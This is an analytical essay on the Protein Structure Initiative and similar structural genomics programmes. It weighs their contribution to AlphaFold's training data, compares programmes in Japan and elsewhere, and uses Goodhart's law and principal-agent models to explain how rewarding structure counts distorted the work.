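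Structural genomics accounted for a larger share of the variety of new structures than of their number. In its pilot phase, the PSI solved about a third of the protein families that were new to the archive. Khafizov and colleagues calculated that structural coverage of known proteins, including reliable homology models, rose from 30% to 40% in ten years. They attributed about half of that increase to structural genomics, which produced only about 10% of the new structures. Without it, coverage would have reached about 35%, a level it had in fact passed about five years before the end of that period. But this estimate covers every structural genomics programme, not just the PSI, and it assumes that other laboratories would not have solved the same proteins.

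There is now better evidence on that last point. In 2006 Chandonia and Brenner could not tell whether the PSI was adding new families or taking them from other laboratories. Chandonia and Brenner (2023), in *Structural Genomics' Role in Innovative Structure Characterization*, looked at what happened afterwards. Between 2003 and 2007 structural genomics centres were solving up to 25 new families a month, and traditional laboratories about as many. Since the programmes ended, the total has fallen to about 20. (These counts are higher than the ones from 2006, probably because the database of families has changed.)

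Other laboratories did not solve more new families after the centres closed, so most of the PSI's new families were probably a real addition rather than ones those laboratories would have solved anyway. Another possible explanation is that the centres had already solved the large, easy families, leaving less for anyone else to do.

The PSI also helped test prediction methods by supplying targets for CASP, the prediction contest that John Moult co-founded in 1994. PSI proteins were useful targets because many had no close relative whose known structure predictors could copy. Berg had credited the PSI with most of the targets, whereas Michalska and Joachimiak write that structural genomics supplied "many" but give no number.

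The PSI had been closed for three years when AlphaFold entered CASP in 2018, but the programme's influence on the contest may still have mattered. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* (2026), Moult said that DeepMind chose structure prediction because the company could tell clearly whether it had succeeded. With too few hard targets, the contest would have been a less convincing test.

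The PSI's technology is its hardest contribution to measure. Annual deposits in the PDB rose from 2,814 in 2001 to 10,819 in 2016, and laboratories around the world were using software and automated synchrotron equipment the PSI had helped develop. If these tools raised other laboratories' output by 5%, they added nearly as many structures as the PSI's own centres did. Michalska and Joachimiak also credit structural genomics with helping set standards for depositing and checking structures, which would have made the training data more consistent. Nobody has estimated the size of either effect.

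Several organisations have nonetheless been confident about the link. Michalska and Joachimiak, whose own centre was part of the PSI, wrote that its unique folds had provided training data and "enormously improved" the predictions at CASP in 2020. In its *Structure Gallery*, the Structural Genomics Consortium, an international partnership, credits its own structures along with everyone else's. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, called public data "essential" in EMBL's *AlphaFold uses open data and AI to discover the 3D protein universe*, but he was talking about public data in general. None of these statements is based on a comparison of models trained with and without structural genomics data.

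### Training on fewer structures

Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) ran the closest available test in *OpenFold*. They rebuilt AlphaFold 2, including the training code DeepMind had not released, and matched its accuracy. They then retrained their version, OpenFold, many times on smaller or less varied sets of structures.

The OpenFold team scored each model on nearly 200 recent structures with lDDT, which compares the distances between atoms in the prediction with those in the real protein. A perfect prediction scores 1. To save computing time, the team stopped most runs after about 7,000 steps. The full training run took about 50,000 hours of processor time, but OpenFold reached roughly 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of that time.

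In the first experiment, the researchers chose protein chains at random from the full set of about 132,000. In the second, they removed whole categories of protein shape, as defined by CATH, a database that sorts protein domains into four broad classes, 42 architectures and 1,385 topologies. A topology is roughly what the PSI's planners called a fold.

| Training set | Protein chains | lDDT |
|---|---|---|
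| Full set (20,000 steps) | about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | above 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| All topologies except 100 kept for testing | not given | 0.806 |
| Half of those topologies | not given | 0.786 |
| 10% of those topologies | about 6,400 | 0.678 |
| 5% of those topologies | 2,000 | 0.567 |
| Mostly helices | 15,400 | 0.689 |
| Mostly sheets | 21,100 | 0.713 |

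(Helices and sheets are the two commonest local arrangements of a protein chain.)

The number of training structures made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. A model trained on a random 7.6% of the data was almost as accurate as one trained on all of it. A model trained on only 1,000 chains scored slightly higher than the first AlphaFold, which was trained on more than 100,000 and had a median score of 0.62 at CASP in 2018. The two were tested on different proteins, however. Ahdritz and colleagues concluded that the new design made AlphaFold 2 about a hundred times more data-efficient than its predecessor.

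The variety of the training chains mattered more than their number. The model trained on 21,100 chains made mostly of beta sheets did much worse than the one trained on 10,000 random chains. Likewise, a model trained on 2,000 chains from 5% of the topologies did worse than one trained on 1,000 chains from across the archive. This supports the PSI's decision to look for unfamiliar proteins rather than just increase the number of solved structures.

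But the need for variety was also limited, since removing half of the topologies from the training data lowered the accuracy score by only 0.02. Ahdritz and colleagues think this is because the model learns mainly from local patterns, such as short fragments and single helices. These recur in many different folds, so a protein with a new overall shape is mostly built from familiar pieces. They wrote that AlphaFold 2 is "hardly constrained by the size or diversity of the PDB".

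Nobody seems to have published the most relevant experiment, retraining a model without the PSI's structures. This would remove about 5% of the archive and far fewer than half of its topologies, since other laboratories have solved proteins with many of the same folds. Judging by the OpenFold results, the average score would probably fall by less than 0.02.

That doesn't settle the question. OpenFold scored 0.90 when fully trained, and we can't tell from the short runs whether a small training set would have been enough to reach that score. The models in these runs had not learned the rarer local structures, or learned to estimate roughly which shapes are physically stable, as the full model does. An average over recently solved proteins is also a poor measure of accuracy on obscure families, where PSI structures might help most. And Ahdritz and colleagues started with a finished design.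 DeepMind's engineers had the whole PDB while they developed that design, and might not have found it with 10,000 chains.

### A late success, or a coincidence?

On one reading, the PSI created a public good before anyone knew how to use it. Its centres solved the structures of proteins that other laboratories had no reason to study and quickly published the results. The critics looked for benefits after seven years, when the most important one was still more than a decade away.

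Mohnen and Gans make an economic argument for this view. A laboratory pays to solve the structure of an unfamiliar protein, but much of the benefit may go to whoever later trains a prediction model. Laboratories will therefore tend to solve too few of these structures unless somebody pays them to solve more.

Mohnen and Gans also found that AlphaFold 2 has made the imbalance worse. They compared experimental activity on about 530,000 proteins before and after its release, according to how much of each protein it predicted with high confidence. For a protein predicted with high confidence along its whole length, total deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and new folds became less common.

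This is good evidence that laboratories neglect unfamiliar proteins, but Mohnen and Gans did not measure how much those proteins improve later models. The OpenFold results suggest that the improvement may be small for predicting the shape of a single chain.

On the other reading, prediction would have arrived without the PSI. At least 95% of the training structures came from outside the programme, mostly from laboratories studying proteins for their own reasons. Prediction still needed more sequences and better-designed methods. Outeiral recalls that structure prediction barely improved between about 2000 and 2010, the PSI's most productive years. Moult's more favourable figures for 2002–2006 counted predictions made from templates, which new structures improve directly. Progress resumed when researchers learned to extract coevolution from sequence alignments, and continued when DeepMind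 applied deep learning to it.

The second reading fits the evidence on AlphaFold 2 better. Without the PSI, DeepMind would probably have had a slightly less varied archive and a model nearly as accurate on average. The first reading is right about the PDB as a whole. UKRI's *Open data key to solving the protein structure prediction problem* attributes AlphaFold's success to long-term research funding, infrastructure and data sharing, but the PSI was one contributor among many.

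The breakthrough came from a better model, which also supports the 2007 panel's complaint that NIGMS had neglected modelling research.

### Which of the 2007 criticisms survive?

AlphaFold 2 has largely resolved two of the panel's objections, that the number of sequences was growing and that models based on distant relatives were inaccurate. Biologists can now get an accurate model in minutes for most single protein chains with many known relatives.

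The panel complained that an isolated structure shows little about complexes, binding or changes of shape. That criticism has held up better, though newer models have made uneven progress on all three.

Predictions have improved most for complexes. Proteins that have worked together for millions of years often coevolve, so alignments of their sequences contain clues about how they fit together. Teams at the 2026 CASP in Rome competed to predict protein complexes, immune complexes and complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA, as well as single chains (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). Moult still lists the behaviour of larger molecular machines among the problems that "certainly aren't fully solved yet".

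Drugs and other small molecules are harder, because they have no evolutionary history for a model to use. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, predicts how proteins bind them, but Outeiral argues that its predictions cannot be trusted as AlphaFold 2's can. He describes a test on an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Researchers changed every amino acid in the enzyme's binding pocket to glycine, the smallest amino acid, to remove the side chains that hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put the ATP in the same position. When the researchers instead filled the pocket with bulky amino acids, the models left the ATP there even though it no longer fitted.

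Isomorphic's newer system, IsoDDE, roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases. The company has said little about how IsoDDE works, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from the system's design or from private data.

AI structure prediction remains weakest on changes of shape. Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold 2 on structures that excluded the alternative shapes of the proteins they planned to test. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that their version predicted 57% of those shapes correctly. Its successes involved small or moderate movements, and it consistently failed on proteins that switch from one fold to another. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) used the same retrained model to test whether some of AlphaFold 2's apparent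 successes came from memorising the answers.

For these problems, the right data seem to matter a great deal. *Ablating Design Choices for Protein Ensemble Generators Across Structural Regimes* (2026) reports tests on a model that predicts the range of shapes a protein can take. Extra design components made no detectable difference, and only changes to the training data improved the results, although the researchers tested only one scale.

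The PSI was not set up to produce such data. Its rules did not count a second structure of the same protein as novel or distinct if the protein was merely in a different shape or had a different drug bound. Those repeats are now some of the most useful structures a laboratory can add. OpenBind, a British project, plans to collect them in bulk. It hopes eventually to solve about 2,000 structures of proteins with small molecules each week, and to measure how tightly each molecule binds.

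The criticism about function also still holds, and it applies to AlphaFold as much as to the PSI, because the function of an unstudied protein remains unstudied after its structure is predicted. The difference is that a prediction costs a few dollars, whereas the PSI spent about $124,000 on each structure it deposited.

### Can a later benefit justify the target?

Supporters of the PSI can fairly say that its planners partly anticipated AlphaFold. In 1998 the planners argued that experimenters should solve a varied sample of proteins and let computers predict the rest. They were right about this, though they expected computers to model each protein on the known structure of a related one. Nobody in the debates of 2007 and 2008 seems to have suggested that the solved structures could be used to train a program to predict the structures of unrelated proteins.

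An unforeseen benefit can show that a programme was more valuable than people thought, but not that its target was a good choice at the time, because other uses of the money would have had unforeseen benefits too. At $250,000–300,000 per structure, traditional laboratories could have solved around 3,000 proteins for the PSI's $860 million. The training set would have been smaller and less varied, but biologists would have had around 3,000 answers to questions they were already asking.

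The argument from delayed value is also too easy to make, because anyone with a large collection can say it will be useful later, and no review can prove them wrong. The argument can help a funder choose between programmes only if its proponents can say in advance which features would make a collection useful for purposes nobody has thought of yet.

The PSI had some of these features. It chose unfamiliar proteins, checked its structures carefully and released them promptly. Its leaders defended these choices at the time, and AlphaFold's success supports them more clearly than any other part of the programme. That success doesn't clearly support the goal of 3,000 structures, because on the OpenFold evidence, 2,000 or 5,000 would have made almost no difference to AlphaFold 2.

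AlphaFold's success also doesn't mean that NIGMS should have continued the PSI. At the PSI's 2008 budget of $68 million a year, continuing from 2015 until AlphaFold 2's release in 2021 would have cost about $400 million, much of it spent on structures that AlphaFold 2 would soon be able to predict.

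## Did similar programmes with different targets do better?

Japan ran a programme much like the PSI at almost the same time. It comfortably exceeded its numerical target and then drew much the same criticism. Other programmes used similar pipelines on proteins that mattered to doctors, drug researchers or specialists in one disease. The evidence that people wanted those structures is better, but there is little evidence of what anyone achieved with them.

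### A project named after its target

Japan's science ministry launched the National Project on Protein Structural and Functional Analyses (NPPSFA) in April 2002. It became known as Protein 3000 because it aimed to determine the basic structures of more than 3,000 proteins in five years. RIKEN, a large government-funded research institute, took on 2,500 of them. Universities and other institutions took the remaining 500, which they chose to fit seven biological themes such as the brain and nervous system.

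*A sociological inquiry into the construction of policy and scientific community* (Fukushima, 2014) traces the Japanese project to a RIKEN plan for an "NMR park", an international centre with a large collection of NMR machines. Officials were reluctant to put so much money into one field, and during the negotiations they replaced the park with a more concrete goal. Scientists then put the number of basic protein structures at 10,000, the same figure that the PSI's leaders later disowned. Japan's target of 3,000 was about a third of that number and was not based on a study of what Japanese biologists needed.

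It was also unclear what the 3,000 referred to. *Target oriented structural genomics*, published by KEK, an accelerator laboratory that took part, described the goal as 3,000 "unique folds". The PSI's planners had projected in 1998 that nature uses only about 1,000 folds, so a target of 3,000 was probably impossible for folds, though it was achievable for proteins.

By the end of March 2007 the project had determined the structures of 4,517 proteins and deposited 3,923 of them in the PDB, according to NPPSFA's *Project Overview*. It had also produced 4,195 papers and 403 patent applications. The total budget was 58 billion yen, roughly $500 million at exchange rates at the time. Michalska and Joachimiak list 2,746 deposits for RIKEN's part of the work.

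Japanese assessments compared these results favourably with the PSI's. *The evolution of structural genomics* (Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower total of 3,199 PDB entries, but credits the project with 1,192 unique protein families against 597 for the PSI. The 597 figure is misleading. It matches Chandonia and Brenner's count of novel protein chains from the pilot centres up to January 2005, so the comparison is between Japan's whole project and part of the PSI's first phase.

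Adjusting for cost removes most of the remaining lead. The PSI's pilot phase produced more than 700 unique structures for $270 million, or at most about $386,000 each. Protein 3000 spent about $420,000 on each of its 1,192. Both sums include equipment that outlasted the projects, so the difference is too small to mean much.

### Why beating the target did not help

Protein 3000 was the most expensive life science project the Japanese government had funded, and critics attacked the distribution of the money and disputed the usefulness of the proteins. Fukushima found several causes for this criticism. Many NMR researchers had wanted the park and resented the production target that replaced it. Ministries disagreed about how to promote life science. Japanese structural biologists had also doubted from the start that solving some basic structures and simulating the rest on computers would work.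 Computational biologists had championed that idea in the United States but had little influence on the Japanese project.

The government's own evaluation of August 2007, quoted in slides published by Japan's Cabinet Office, was more favourable. It praised the project for far exceeding its target and solving the structures of some large, difficult complexes. But it found that researchers had made almost no progress on membrane proteins, which were important and hard.

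Like the PSI, the project left useful equipment behind. It improved the beamlines at two synchrotrons and opened RIKEN's NMR pipeline to outside users, including companies.

Standley and colleagues argue that the critics judged the structures too soon. (Standley worked at the Japanese branch of the PDB during the project.) One of their reasons is that AlphaFold depended on the PDB, but this is weak evidence about any one programme. Their other reason is a case history.

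In 2008 immunologists found that mice without a protein called Zc3h12a developed severe immune disease, but nobody knew what the protein did. Standley compared part of its sequence with known structures and got only weak matches. One match was a bacterial protein of unknown function, in which the amino acids shared with Zc3h12a formed a tight cluster. The bacterial protein was shaped like enzymes that cut RNA, which have a similar cluster at their active site. The researchers therefore predicted that Zc3h12a cuts RNA too, and experiments confirmed it. The protein, now called Regnase-1, restrains immune cells. Standley and colleagues point out that structural biologists who studied only "interesting" proteins would probably have skipped the bacterial one.

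The structure of the bacterial protein VPA0982 is one of the best examples of an obscure structure proving useful, but the PSI produced it. Standley and colleagues describe the protein as a Protein 3000 target, whereas the PDB entry by Tan, Duggan and colleagues (2007), *Crystal structure of a protein of unknown function VPA0982 from Vibrio parahaemolyticus*, credits the PSI's Midwest centre. The example counts against Petsko's view that a structure is worth little unless somebody is already studying the protein, but one case among thousands of structures doesn't show how often obscure structures proved useful.

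### Japan starts again from the targets

Japan changed its approach before Protein 3000 finished. In June 2006 a working group advised the science ministry that solving a structure was the start of research, not its goal, according to the ministry's summary of the group's report. The group wanted the next project to target harder proteins that mattered to medicine and biology, and it wanted researchers from other fields to help choose them so that the choice did not depend only on structural biologists' interests.

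Japan's Targeted Proteins Research Program ran from 2007 to 2011. The government's science council told the ministry to avoid proteins that industry would study anyway and to pick important ones that were too risky for companies. The ministry set up a committee of specialists in medicine, food, the environment and structural biology. According to the council's 2008 follow-up, the committee looked for difficult structures and for proteins that Japanese researchers had discovered. The second criterion had more to do with national credit than with need.

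The committee chose 13 networks of proteins. Research teams then competed for grants to work on them and could also propose other targets. The first competition left two of the 13 without a team, so the ministry held another. The committee had chosen targets by importance, and the available scientists could not cover them all. A centre that chooses its own proteins seldom has this problem.

Japan's Council for Science and Technology Policy (2013) judged that the finished programme had largely achieved what was expected. Teams had determined the structures of membrane proteins that earlier efforts had failed to solve, including a receptor involved in hay fever and other allergies. They had also worked out how a plant hormone that controls drought tolerance acts on its receptor. Companies had begun developing drugs from some of the results.

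The programme filed 62 patent applications, compared with 403 for Protein 3000. This drop is not a sign of failure, because its managers had stopped trying to maximise the number and had decided to apply only where they saw a prospect of industrial use. They had licensed 14 inventions by the time of the evaluation. No licence figure is available for Protein 3000, so it is impossible to say which programme's patents were worth more.

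The council also criticised the programme because most of its work on food and the environment was still basic research. All the programme officers were academics, and the council thought that including some officers with industrial applications in mind might have led to more use of the results.

The lack of a headline number may also have hurt the programme politically. In 2009 a government spending review called its evaluation inadequate and recommended cutting its budget by a fifth to a half. The ministry reduced the annual budget from 5 billion to 4.3 billion yen. Over five years the programme received 21.3 billion yen of a planned 37.1 billion. The review examined many public projects, so a clear production target might not have protected the budget, but it would have made it easier for the managers to answer the criticism.

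### Human proteins for drug research

The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), a public-private partnership that began in 2003, worked from lists of proteins agreed with its funders, who included drug companies. It chose whole families of human proteins relevant to medicine so that its staff could use the same methods on related proteins and compare the results, according to *SGC* (Lee, Atienza-Herrero and colleagues, 2009), most of whose authors worked there. The consortium also studied proteins from parasites, such as those that cause malaria.

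The SGC put its structures in the public domain without restriction. *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships* (de Vrueh and Crommelin, 2017) classes it as a "precompetitive" partnership. In such a partnership, drug companies that normally compete join universities in sharing early findings they all need, and they avoid patent disputes by stopping before anyone has a product to sell.

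The SGC still counted structures. It had released more than 800 by October 2009, more than 700 of them "novel and unique". It supplied 20.5% of the novel structures that the PDB released in 2008. The PSI's share from mid-2005 to September 2008 was also a little over 20%, so the SGC appears to have matched the PSI on the PSI's own measure while working on proteins of clear medical interest.

The two figures probably don't measure the same thing. Lee and colleagues do not define "novel", but the SGC's definition was probably looser than the PSI's. Members of one human protein family are often more than 30% identical, and under the PSI's rule most of them would no longer count as novel once the first was solved. A looser definition suited the SGC's purpose, because a chemist designing a drug for one member of a family needs to know how it differs from its relatives.

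The SGC also started with more information about each protein than the PSI usually had. Its targets had known biochemical functions, and often known roles in the body, so its scientists could relate a protein's structure to its function.

Like the PSI, the SGC could not write a paper on every structure. In 2005 it launched iSee, which combined an expert's explanation with three-dimensional views that readers could open by clicking on the text. Lee and colleagues wrote that its intended "customers" were scientists who knew little about structures, such as medicinal chemists and clinicians. By 2009 the SGC had made more than 500 of these packages, covering over 600 structures, or about three-quarters of its output. The JCSG's TOPSAN pages served a similar purpose.

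Readers had downloaded the iSee packages more than 25,000 times, or about 50 times per package. This shows interest, but downloads are also easy to count, and Lee and colleagues do not report what readers did next.

By then the SGC was also making chemical probes. A probe is a small molecule that acts on a particular protein, typically by blocking it, so that researchers can see what changes in a cell. A structure can show where a drug might bind, but not whether blocking the protein would help a patient. Drug researchers need to find that out, a step called target validation, before they commit money to a drug. The SGC planned to give the probes away, starting with those for kinases, which switch other proteins on and off, and for proteins that control which genes are active.

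### Proteins that outsiders asked for

In 2007, another part of the NIH, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, set up two infectious disease centres, in Chicago and Seattle. Michalska and Joachimiak, who belong to the Chicago centre, report that the centres had solved more than 2,700 structures by 2021, and that other scientists had nominated the proteins for over half of them.

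That is at least 1,350 structures. At the PSI, "community" structures made up only about 9% of the total. A nomination is evidence that somebody wanted the structure before the centre began work, which the PSI lacked for most of its targets. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the institute paid for the work and asking required little of the nominator.

The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether the centres could respond to an urgent need. Scientists worldwide had solved about 20 structures of proteins from the first SARS virus between 2003 and 2007. By spring 2021 they had solved more than 1,200 from SARS-CoV-2, which causes COVID-19. The two centres contributed about 10% of these, or some 120. Their working pipelines and staff who already studied pathogens presumably helped them start quickly.

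The contrast with 2003 is due more to changes outside the centres than to the centres themselves. Far more laboratories worked on the second virus, and cryo-electron microscopy had become a powerful method by then. Groups outside the centres solved the other 90% of the structures. Michalska and Joachimiak say the structures were needed to assist drug and vaccine development, but they do not trace a drug or vaccine to a structure that the centres solved.

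The tuberculosis consortium, which NIH had dropped from PSI-2 despite its ties to biologists, worked only on proteins from the tuberculosis bacterium that had known functions or might make drug targets. It continued with money from various sources and had made 344 deposits by 2021, probably most of them after it left the PSI.

### How far the comparison goes

The table sets out who chose the proteins in each programme and the best evidence that anyone used the results.

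| Programme | Who chose the proteins | Main figure reported | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-2 | Mostly the centres, to cover large families | Distinct and novel structures | Methods widely used; about 20% of PSI structures in papers by 2010 |
| Protein 3000 | RIKEN and other research institutions | 4,517 structures against a target of 3,000 | Companies used the NMR pipeline; little on the structures |
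| Targeted Proteins Research Program | A committee from several fields, then competing teams | Progress on 13 protein networks | 14 licences; some drug development under way |
| SGC | Its scientists and funders | More than 800 structures by 2009 | 25,000 downloads of explanatory packages |
| Infectious disease centres | Outside scientists for more than half | More than 2,700 structures by 2021 | Nominations; about 120 SARS-CoV-2 structures |
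| Tuberculosis consortium | Specialists in the disease | 344 deposits by 2021 | Drug researchers using nine structures, according to a member |

Nobody has measured all six in the same way, and most of the evidence comes from people who worked in them or funded them. The totals are also a poor measure of efficiency, because a human protein usually takes more work than a bacterial one and the infectious disease centres had 14 years to reach their total. Those centres also started after the PSI had spent seven years developing pipelines, and Joachimiak had run the PSI's Midwest centre, so some of their success came from the PSI's investment.

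Comparing programmes within one organisation avoids some of these problems. In Japan, the same ministry ran Protein 3000, which had a production target, and then a second programme with a list of important proteins. The second programme got further with membrane proteins and had a better reception. But it also had newer beamlines, and *TP Atlas* describes it as building on the knowledge and pipelines of Protein 3000.

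A smaller example is the Midwest centre, which worked in PSI:Biology with biologists studying how organisms make natural chemicals. The partnership produced 68 deposits and 38 peer-reviewed papers. That is more than one paper for every two structures, although a paper can cover several structures and a structure can appear in several papers. Across the PSI, only about one structure in five had a paper. The centre had much the same pipeline as before, but it now had partners who wanted to know what the proteins did and had time to write about them.

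## Why does rewarding a count distort the work?

Before the PSI, a new structure usually meant that somebody had learned something about the protein, but in the PSI it often did not. Economists and other researchers have several explanations for how an indicator can become less useful once a funder rewards it, and some fit the PSI much better than others.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked incomes, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had targeted.

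In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He later called this a throwaway line based on limited observation, in an account that a banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

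The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about the statistics governments use to judge social programmes. The more an indicator influences decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

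Rewarding the number of structures distorted which proteins the PSI centres chose and led them to spend little time learning from those proteins. There is little sign that it corrupted the count itself, since the structures were real and NIGMS's panel found them as good as anyone else's.

Goodhart also noted that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may therefore tolerate manipulation. The PSI had a conflict of interest of this kind, because in December 2007 most members of its steering committee were centre directors, whose work the metrics would be used to judge. According to NIGMS, the committee consisted of fourteen centre directors, three NIH staff and five outside scientists, and one of its subcommittees covered goals and metrics.

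### An agent with two tasks

Neither law explains why a reward can do harm even when everyone is honest. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills, but the school also wants the teacher to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which are hard to measure. The teacher has limited time, so a bonus for test scores leads the teacher to spend less of it encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

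In the simplest version of the model, a principal (an employer or funder) hires an agent who puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another.

- B(t₁, t₂) is what the work is worth to the principal, and C(t₁, t₂) is what the effort costs the agent.
- The principal observes only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ². Nothing measures t₂.
- The agent's pay is αx + β, where β is a fixed wage and α is the reward for each unit of measured output.

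The agent chooses the efforts that maximise αt₁ − C. Knowing this, the principal sets α to maximise the combined gain to both of them, which is B − C − ½rα²σ². The last term is the cost to the agent of an uncertain income, and r is the agent's dislike of risk. If the agent puts some effort into each task, the best reward is:

α = (B₁ − sB₂) / (1 + rσ²k)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and s is the effort that the agent withdraws from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. The remaining term, k, is how steeply the agent's costs rise with more of the measured task. (In terms of the cost function's second derivatives, s is C₁₂/C₂₂ and k is C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂.)

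The denominator reflects the older argument for weak rewards, that a noisy measure makes pay risky. The numerator adds the new argument that an extra unit of measured work gains B₁ but displaces unmeasured work worth sB₂.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the measurement is perfect, so the denominator is 1, and that B₁ is 1 and s is 0.8. If the unmeasured work is worth 0.5 per unit, the best reward is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If it is worth 1.25, the best reward is zero. If it is worth 2, the best reward is negative, so the funder would ideally penalise output. An agent can usually avoid a penalty by producing less, so in practice the best choice is no reward, even though the output is useful and the measure is perfect.

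Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how courteous or attentive to detail the builder is. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract pays a fixed wage. This result depends on people doing some work without a bonus, which seems a reasonable assumption for scientists.

The PSI fits the model fairly well. NIGMS tracked the number, novelty and technical quality of the structures, and all three held up. Writing papers and following up interesting proteins competed with production for staff time, and the centres fell behind on both. The model also implies that a strong reward helps any unmeasured task that makes the measured one easier, because s is then negative. Better robots and software, for example, raised a centre's output, and even many of the PSI's critics valued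 its methods.

But the centres might have neglected function anyway, because NIGMS had told them to leave it to others. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a similar division makes sense, with the easily measured tasks grouped into one job with strong rewards and the others into a second job with weaker ones. This works only if somebody does the second job, and few biologists were waiting for the PSI's structures. The NIGMS panel also doubted that anyone could separate the two jobs without loss, because it thought the best structural work was part of research into a larger biological problem.

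The model leaves out one good reason for counting, which is that counts can help a funder choose among centres. It has a single agent whose costs the principal knows. NIH had to decide which centres to renew, and a fixed budget with no measures would have given it little basis for choosing.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a programme has a budget of 100. An easy item costs 1 and is worth 0.1, while a hard item costs 5 and is worth 2. The programme can buy 100 easy items with a total value of 10, or 20 hard ones with a total value of 40. If the funder rewards the count, the staff will choose the easy items and, without cheating, deliver five times as many items with a quarter of the total value.

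The funder might try a novelty weight, which gives an item a point only if nothing similar exists. This stops the staff from making the same easy item repeatedly. But if there are plenty of new easy items, the staff can still score 100 points by making those, compared with 20 by making hard ones. They would switch to hard items only if each one scored more than five points.

The PSI's novelty rule seems to have reduced repetition. Michalska and Joachimiak report that about 64% of pilot-phase structures were unique, compared with 85% of the running total at the end of PSI-2. Some of the rise may reflect looser use of the word "unique". But the rule gave no extra credit for a protein that was difficult or that somebody needed.

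A quota has more effect. If the funder reserves 15% of the budget for hard items, the programme buys 85 easy items and 3 hard ones, and the value rises to 14.5. With a 40% quota, it buys 60 easy items and 8 hard ones, for a value of 22. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that organisations often use constraints instead of rewards when they cannot measure performance well. The quota's effect still depends on what qualifies as hard. If the staff fill the 15% with items that cost 5 but are worth only 0.5, the value falls back to 10.

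The funder could instead ask judges to score each item's value and buy the items with the highest scores relative to their cost. A hard item yields 0.4 units of value per unit of budget and an easy one 0.1, so the judges could overrate or underrate every item by almost a factor of two and still rank every hard item above every easy one. Even with scores this rough, the funder would still buy 20 hard items.

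However, the total score would overstate the items' value. Suppose the staff propose 40 hard items, all worth 2, and the judges score half of them at 1.5 and half at 2.5. The programme buys the 20 with the higher score. Their scores total 50, but the items are worth only 40.

Rare but very large errors do much more damage. Suppose the staff also propose 1,000 easy items, and the judges mistake one in ten for a breakthrough and score it 3. These 100 items look like far better value than any hard one, so the programme spends its whole budget on them and produces a total value of 10.

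El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the benefit of further optimising an imperfect measure depends on the tail of its error distribution, meaning how often extreme errors occur. When extreme errors are common enough, further optimisation can become useless or even harmful.

| Rule | What the programme buys | Items | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
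| Count | 100 easy | 100 | 10 |
| Novelty weight | 100 easy, all new | 100 | 10 |
| 15% quota for hard items | 85 easy, 3 hard | 88 | 14.5 |
| 40% quota for hard items | 60 easy, 8 hard | 68 | 22 |
| Value score with moderate errors | 20 hard | 20 | 40 |
| Value score with rare, huge errors | 100 easy | 100 | 10 |

These results depend on the values chosen. If an easy item were worth more than 0.4, rewarding the count would lead to the right choice of items. Much of the argument between the PSI's supporters and Petsko was about how much a typical structure was worth, which neither side could measure.

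### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law and note that they often occur together.

**Regressional** distortion affects every imperfect measure. The measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

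For example, the PSI centres searched for new folds by choosing proteins with unfamiliar sequences. Some of these turned out to have familiar shapes, which helps explain why new folds were much rarer than Brenner and Levitt had predicted. *An assessment of the amount of untapped fold level novelty* suggests that biased sampling of organisms may explain some of the lack of new folds.

In the **extremal** case, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not far outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure.

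This fits the PSI's diminishing returns. Around 1990, about half of the proteins with no recognisable relative in the archive had a new fold, but by 2000 under a quarter did. Later structures also allowed researchers to model fewer new proteins, as the centres used up the large families. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as a sharp change that is hard to anticipate, but the PSI's decline was gradual, and its planners already had the figures on folds when the programme began.

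The distortion is **causal** when someone raises the measure in a way that bypasses whatever used to link it to the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by changing them, without helping the pupils learn more.

This best explains the PSI's problem with function. In an ordinary laboratory, a biologist's question about a protein led to both its structure and the experiments that made sense of it. The PSI produced structures without starting from such a question. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) reports that more than 80% of structures from outside structural genomics appear in a journal, compared with about 20% of those from structural genomics groups. Still, the PSI only weakened the link between determining a protein's structure and understanding its function, because some of its structures themselves suggested a function.

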